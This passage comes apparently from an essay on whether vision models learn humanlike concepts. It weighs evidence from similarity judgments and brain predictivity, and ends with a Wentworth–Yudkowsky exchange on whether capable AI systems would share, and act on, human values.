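
For vision models past human accuracy, this implies that accuracy alone should make little difference to how humanlike their representations are, and that changes in data, objectives or sensory inputs should matter more. The evidence fits this forecast better than the others. Objectives and training data clearly affected how well models matched human similarity judgments, while ImageNet accuracy did not. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also matched the brain better than those trained on satellite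 or cell images.

Networks trained on similar images also share many errors that people do not make. If every difference from people were noise or incomplete learning, different networks should differ from people in different ways. Shi and colleagues found a related effect in a small theoretical model, where two learners with different training objectives produced the same order of distances between items but different distances. Several of their theoretical predictions failed in real trained networks, so this result is only weak support.

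Two findings fit this account less well. First, different architectures reached similar brain predictivity once they had enough data, although the account treats architecture as part of a network's Umwelt. Bosch and colleagues can reply that flexible readouts hide real differences between networks. Second, training on cell images made a network more brainlike, although most people rarely see such images. For this result, the researchers can appeal to convergent evolution. Light-sensing cells evolved independently several times, which in their view shows that similar solutions can arise when constraints match at a deeper level.

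Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any agreement can count as overlap in constraints and almost any disagreement as a lack of overlap. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which constraints matter and how much. Bosch and colleagues suggest training networks on much less human data, with different senses and bodies, to find where they stop resembling people.

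### From image classifiers to general systems

Applying these results to general AI systems is risky because ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of capability. A model can gain several points by getting better at telling dog breeds apart, or by learning quirks of the labels, without learning more about dogs in general. The lack of a link between ImageNet accuracy and humanlike similarity judgments may therefore reflect the limits of ImageNet as a measure more than a property of capable systems.

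General systems also learn from enormous amounts of text, a source of human concepts that image classifiers lack. This makes them more likely to share many human concepts, and it fits the good results of several models trained on images with text. But this route differs from the one in the numbered argument, because a system that learns concepts from human writing might resemble people even if the world favoured no particular concepts. In that case, the resemblance could weaken as the system learned more from other sources.

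Bosch and colleagues expect that a huge model combining the perspectives of many different systems would still have to select the information relevant to a given situation, and that only parts of it would resemble any one animal or person. A very capable system could then contain human concepts in full without using them in most of its work. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that human representations are of little help for some problems, including protein folding and drug design. Systems built to do well on such problems may therefore represent them differently than people do.

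The vision results also deserve serious attention because vision has richer data for comparing models with people than any other area, including millions of similarity judgments, hundreds of thousands of importance maps, and recordings from human and monkey brains. Claims about shared concepts in other areas usually rest on much less evidence.

Everyday objects should also be an easy case for shared concepts. Wentworth describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Yudkowsky gave a more graded view in his reply to the 2024 essay. He expects AI systems to share with humans some concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, such as "electron". He expects less overlap in concepts tied to possible actions, and the least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. His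 example is "easy to understand", which might have no counterpart in a system with no sense of effort. He considers human values heavily reflective.

Wentworth is more hopeful about values. He accepts that they are not objects like trees, but compares them to a tree's branching pattern, a property that a good model of trees would include. By the same reasoning, a system that predicts people well would need some representation of what they value. This argument gives more support to the claim that human values could be read from a system than to the claim that the system would act on them. Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about the second claim. He doubts that current training methods could reliably make a system pursue human values, even if it represented them accurately.

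Success with photographs of dogs and tables would be weak evidence that models share human values, because these images test people's most concrete concepts. Failure would be stronger evidence. If broadly capable models trained on photographs taken by people still organised familiar objects differently from people, it would be harder to expect agreement on concepts such as fairness or harm. Existing studies do not show such a failure, because they mostly rank models by ImageNet accuracy, and broader training has often brought models closer to people.
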